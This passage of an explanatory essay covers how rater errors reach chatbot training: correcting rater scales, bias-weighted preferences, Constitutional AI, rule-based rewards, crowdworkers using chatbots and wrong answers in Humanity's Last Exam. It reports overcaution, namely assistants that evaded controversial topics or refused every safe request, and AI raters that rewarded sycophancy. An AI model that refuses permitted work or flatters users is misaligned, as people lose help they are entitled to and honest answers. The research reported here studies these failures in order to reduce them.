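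Much of the improvement came from the offsets. This part appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they contained no information about the answers, because knowing that someone tends to score high helps predict their next score. The slopes added less.

The method can therefore correct for leniency, severity and a narrow or wide use of the scale. It almost never changes which of two answers scores higher, because a line with a positive slope keeps scores in the same order. In Raj's test, the reward model picked the answer people preferred 68.34% of the time both before and after the correction. If the reward model favours padding, it will still do so after the correction. Blending also pulls each rater towards the average, which includes any bias that all of them share. Raj measures success by how well the method predicts the same people's other scores, so a rater's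 lasting errors count as part of what it should predict.

Changing the scale of the rewards can still affect a chatbot's training. In the formula for ideal training under RLHF, adding the same number to every reward changes nothing, but doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the optimization pressure. Raj reports a reinforcement learning test in which the uncorrected reward collapsed once the model moved far enough from its starting point, while the corrected reward did not.

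### Trusting some choices less than others

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct errors that most raters share. They use a version of the Bradley-Terry model with an extra number, β, for how reliably people choose the answer with the higher score:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(score of A − score of B))

Developers usually give β the same value for every comparison. Raising or lowering it for all of them stretches or shrinks the scores but leaves any bias in place. Horter and colleagues instead have an AI judge estimate the chance that a cognitive bias influenced each choice, and set

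β = 1 / (1 + e^−k(θ − chance of bias))

θ is the chance of bias at which β falls to a half, and k determines how sharply β falls. Suppose three out of four raters choose a biased answer. The judge puts the chance of bias at 80% for each of their choices and 20% for the fourth rater's. If k is 10 and θ is 0.5, the three biased choices get a β of about 0.05 each and the other gets 0.95. When fitting begins and the two answers have equal scores, each choice affects the scores in proportion to its β. The three biased choices have a combined weight of about 0.15, so the fourth rater's choice outweighs them.

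The researchers tested this without human raters. They used a dataset of questions about 29 cognitive biases, each with an unbiased and a biased answer, and marked the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of the comparisons. They then trained a small language model, which had given the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training. The table shows how often it gave the unbiased answer after training.

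| Biased choices for each unbiased one | Same β for all choices | β adjusted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When biased choices outnumbered unbiased ones three to one, the standard method almost completely adopted the bias, and other fixed values of β did no better. The adjusted method improved on the untrained model even at five to one.

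The improvement depended on which biases the judge could recognise. Compared with the standard method, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four on which it did little better than chance. For some biases, the judge tended to mistake the unbiased answer for the biased one, so Horter and colleagues checked it against 20 examples of each bias with known answers and reversed its scores where necessary. They also used known answers to choose k and θ.

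This method can correct an error that every rater makes, because the judge and the known answers supply information that the raters' choices don't contain. Overlapping records and individual rating scales can't correct such an error. A judge could also give less weight to choices of longer answers, but only if it treated a preference for length as a bias. If raters wanted the extra detail, the correction would discard a real preference.

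Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people risks paternalism, but say they do so only where decades of psychological experiments have found people to be less rational. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This must be wrong because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But the rules of probability can't be used to check people's judgments about how long a helpful answer should be.

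## Rules, AI raters and paid experts in place of crowd raters

A developer can replace raters instead of correcting their choices. Anthropic did this for one kind of judgment in 2022, after an assistant trained on crowdworkers' ratings had learned to dodge questions. It often refused to discuss controversial topics, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to crowdworkers rewarding evasive answers to harmful requests.

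The workers were probably following Anthropic's instructions, which were to choose the more harmless of two answers, and a reply like "I can't answer that" is harmless.

### Principles in place of harm ratings

Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles in ordinary language. One is to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". In the first of two training stages, a model answered prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, criticised each answer against a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. The researchers trained a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model judged which fitted a randomly drawn principle better.

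This produced 182,831 comparisons about harm without any human ratings. The researchers combined them with 135,296 comparisons in which crowdworkers had judged helpfulness, trained a reward model on both sets, and continued as in ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harm ratings. It was also almost never evasive, and usually explained why it objected to a request. But for these tests Anthropic had told the workers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless answers, while the workers who gave the older ratings had no such instruction. The experiment therefore changed the instructions as well as the rater, and human raters with better instructions might also have produced a less evasive assistant.

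Too much training on the AI ratings also made the assistant harsh towards some users and led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, as did limiting the AI judge's confidence. When the judge reasoned step by step, it usually gave its choice a probability near 100%, which under the Bradley-Terry model implies a very large gap between the two answers' scores. Bai and colleagues got the best results by keeping all the judge's probabilities between 40% and 60%.

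### Rules that a model can check

In one OpenAI experiment, some annotators ranking answers to people who mentioned self-harm favoured answers that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users elsewhere. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) also describes a model that refused every safe request in the paper's test after training on annotators' safety ratings.

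The individual ratings behind that second failure may all have been right. Annotators were supposed to produce varied answers to each prompt and score them, but the instructions didn't say how often a safe request should come with an example of a bad refusal. Only a third of the data on safe requests included one. As a result, the reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model learned to score refusals of safe requests almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety ratings made up just 1% of that training data. The researchers had to add low-ranked refusals by hand.

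They then tried replacing the safety ratings with rules. They divided OpenAI's policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user", and had a language model estimate the probability that each was true. These probabilities adjust the reward directly:

total reward = reward model's score + Σ weight × P(statement is true), summed over the statements

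Suppose the reward model gives a helpful answer to a safe question 2 points and a refusal 1.9. If "refuses to help" has a weight of −3 for safe questions, and the grader gives a 90% probability that the second answer refuses, that answer's reward falls to 1.9 − (0.9 × 3) = −0.8, so training now strongly favors the helpful answer.

The table shows how researchers on the team judged answers from three large models without knowing which model wrote each answer. The second row shows the model trained on the corrected ratings.

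| Safety training | Answers without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None, only helpfulness ratings | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Annotators' ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules reduced safety slightly but prevented most of the needless refusals. The researchers still had to label 518 answers themselves to refine the grader's instructions. The rules also required a capable grader. The largest one judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest only 44%.

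A rule can still contain the hotline mistake. If its writer thinks only of American users, the grader will apply the mistake to every conversation. But anyone who reads the rule can spot the problem, and correcting it doesn't require a new round of ratings. Mu and colleagues expect rules to be harder to write for subjective tasks, such as judging an essay.

### AI raters have habits too

AI raters don't always follow the principles they are given. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which Gemma, a Google model, chose between answers using Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight, consistent with the strong preference for agreement found in other AI evaluators. Because this reward model scored named behaviours separately, the researchers could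 see the unwanted weight and fit another version in which it could not be positive.

How a developer sets out the task also affects an AI rater's answers. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 3,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled on five different screens. They tried 12 designs, asking about offensive language and hate speech together or separately, showing tweets one at a time or in groups of six, and sometimes asking for a confidence score. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design.

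A model's labels agreed closely across identical runs, with a median agreement of 0.91 (1 is perfect), but the median fell to 0.76 when the design changed. Agreement with the majority of human annotators was only 0.54. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design.

A developer who tested an AI rater by rerunning the same prompt would see the 0.91 and might conclude that the labels were good. High agreement among annotators who share a mistaken guideline can mislead in the same way.

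There is no standard correction either. When tweets were grouped in sixes, three models labelled more of them as hate speech and four labelled fewer. Asking both questions together had made people label fewer tweets as offensive, but models labelled nearly 3 percentage points more when the question about offensive language came first. Asking models how confident they were also changed their labels, and the confidence scores were a poor guide to whether people would agree with the labels.

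People are also sensitive to task design. Human annotators hadn't been asked how confident they were, so Reiter and colleagues compared them with the models using only designs that didn't ask for confidence. The models' results varied 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech. These ratios are approximate because the human and AI designs were not identical. The study included no Claude or Gemini models. The researchers also didn't train anything on the labels, so it is unknown how much of this variation would reach a trained model.

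### People with better tools

The company Skywork AI compared human and AI checking more directly while building a new set of reward models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with a reward model trained on a small, carefully filtered dataset. They then added preference pairs that people or AI models had checked, and measured the change in the reward model's average score on several benchmarks. The table combines two of their experiments.

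| Who checked the added pairs | Change in score |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| AI models alone | +0.1 |
| People following the full procedure | +2.3 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| People who saw only the conversation and two answers | +0.4 |
| People who also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed | +1.1 |
| People who also had search engines and AI assistants | +3.2 |

The second experiment suggests that the information and tools people had gave them most of their large advantage over AI judges in the first. Without help, people added only 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference that the choice of data alone could produce. Under the full procedure, annotators had to look up facts and have a model run any code, and they remained responsible for the final choice. Few raters with five minutes per task could work this way.

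Liu and colleagues also found that AI models did better when shown similar pairs that people had already checked, which raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points compared with AI checking alone. They used this combined method on a much larger scale and ended up with 26 million pairs. They ran these comparisons only in the first of eight rounds, so the gains might differ in later ones.

By contrast, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. But when the researchers swapped the winner and loser in pairs that their checks had rejected, adding those pairs raised the best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. Swapping random labels would not help, so many of the rejected labels must have been wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards. Some of those benchmarks themselves rely on human preferences, so they might not reveal a bias that people share.

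### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

Sometimes an AI replaces the human recorder without the developer knowing. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 for each summary of a medical abstract, around 1 June 2023. They trained a classifier to tell older human summaries from ChatGPT's, and it flagged between 33% and 46% of the workers' summaries as AI-written, depending on how certain it had to be. There were only 46 summaries, so the true share could be well outside that range. Keystroke records showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting, and the stricter version of the classifier flagged none of these, which gives its results some support.

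A month later, a follow-up on Prolific found that about a third of workers used a chatbot for the same task. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) then found that asking workers not to use chatbots, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, reduced the estimated share from 28% to 16%.

The suspected chatbot summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' key terms, compared with 31% for the human ones, but they were also more alike. A developer who wants accurate summaries may be glad of them, but no one can learn from them how people summarise, even if every summary is good.

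Newer estimates of chatbot use vary widely. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same short survey on two platforms in July and August 2025, with about 50 people on each. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk of using chatbots, based on copying, pasting and participants' own admissions. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk didn't solve the problem, since 29% of the responses were then irrelevant or answers like "yes".

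A study funded by Prolific found much less. It flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The study looked for surveys that software had completed, whereas Xu and Malkin also counted people who pasted in a chatbot's text. The political scientist Sean Westwood pointed out that Prolific has a financial interest in the result and has not let outside researchers test its detector. But Xu and Malkin's figure for Mechanical Turk may not describe ordinary workers, because 41% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination.

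In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing chatbot-written responses. About one in seven of those 44 kept such responses without treating them differently.

These studies covered writing tasks and surveys, so they don't show how often people use chatbots to choose labels. If it became common, majority votes would offer less protection. Suppose five people label each item, and each has a 40% chance of asking the same chatbot, which always gives the same answer to a given item. At least three of them will ask it on about 32% of items, and its answer will then be the majority label whatever the others choose. On those items, the developer would count five judgments when usually only two or three were independent.

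### Experts who write the marking scheme

AI companies also pay doctors, lawyers, scientists and other professionals to write tasks and the criteria for grading answers, known as a rubric. This suits work with no single correct answer. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might write a rubric that gives an answer five points for recommending emergency care and deducts three for suggesting a drug without asking about allergies. A model can then use the rubric to grade any number of answers.

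*From Constitutions to Control* argues that a reward model based on a rubric has less opportunity to learn biases that depend on features the rubric leaves out. But it also can't reward good qualities that the rubric omits. An expert's mistake can also spread further than a rater's. If a doctor writing a rubric forgets to mention allergies, the omission affects every answer the model grades with that rubric, while a rater who misjudges a pair of answers affects only one comparison.

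Expertise does not protect people from poor working conditions either, as the Outlier worker with a business background found. The Uber and Google contractors in Bitter's 2026 report also described long hours and chaotic scheduling, despite their better pay.

### Questions chosen because models got them wrong

Experts' answers are easier to check when each question is supposed to have only one. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of 2,500 difficult academic questions, written by specialists from around the world, with answers that were supposed to be clear and easy for others to verify. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, audited the test's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of those tools and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted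 about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the remaining 20%, the verdict depended on interpretation.

The way the organisers chose questions helps to explain this. They accepted a question only if leading AI models had failed to give the official answer. A question could pass this test because it was hard, or because the official answer was wrong and the models were right. If models always miss the official answer when it is wrong, then

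share of accepted questions with wrong answers = w / (w + f × (1 − w))

Here w is the share of submitted questions with a wrong official answer, and f is how often models fail the questions whose official answer is right. Suppose w is 5% and f is 10%. Of 1,000 submitted questions, models fail all 50 with wrong official answers and 95 of the 950 with right ones, and these 145 questions are accepted. About 34% of the accepted questions then have wrong answers, although the experts were right 95% of the time. If better models fail only 5% of the questions with right answers, the share rises to 51%. Selecting ImageNet photographs that models got wrong collected bad labels in the same way.

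Human reviewers could have removed these questions. But they spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

The organisers responded by running their own checks and revising their paper in September 2025. Their experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset, or 25% under another way of counting disagreement. The error rate therefore depends on how much disagreement it takes to call an answer wrong, and published research can be mistaken too. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, and a team at Alibaba later published a revised version of the exam, which Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *HLE-Verified*.

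The audit shows that a model could lose points on Humanity's Last Exam for being right. It doesn't show that any model learned these errors, because the exam is a test, not training data. Selecting tasks the same way would do more damage in training. Developers have good reason to train on tasks that models currently fail, because a model learns little from tasks it always solves. But if the official answer is wrong, reinforcement learning will reward the model for repeating the expert's mistake and penalise it for the correct answer.

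### How much human rating remains

Leading developers' documents don't show how much they still rely on human preference ratings. Chalkidis found this gap in their 2025 documents, and the companies don't appear to have published a breakdown for their 2026 models.

Raters could still influence a model after its developer stopped hiring them. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI judge that reasoned step by step had been trained on crowdworkers' helpfulness ratings. OpenAI added its rules to a reward model also based on human rankings of helpfulness. A bias in those older ratings, such as a preference for agreement, could pass through an AI judge or a reused reward model into a chatbot that no crowdworker had rated. None of these studies traced a particular bias from the ratings to such a chatbot.
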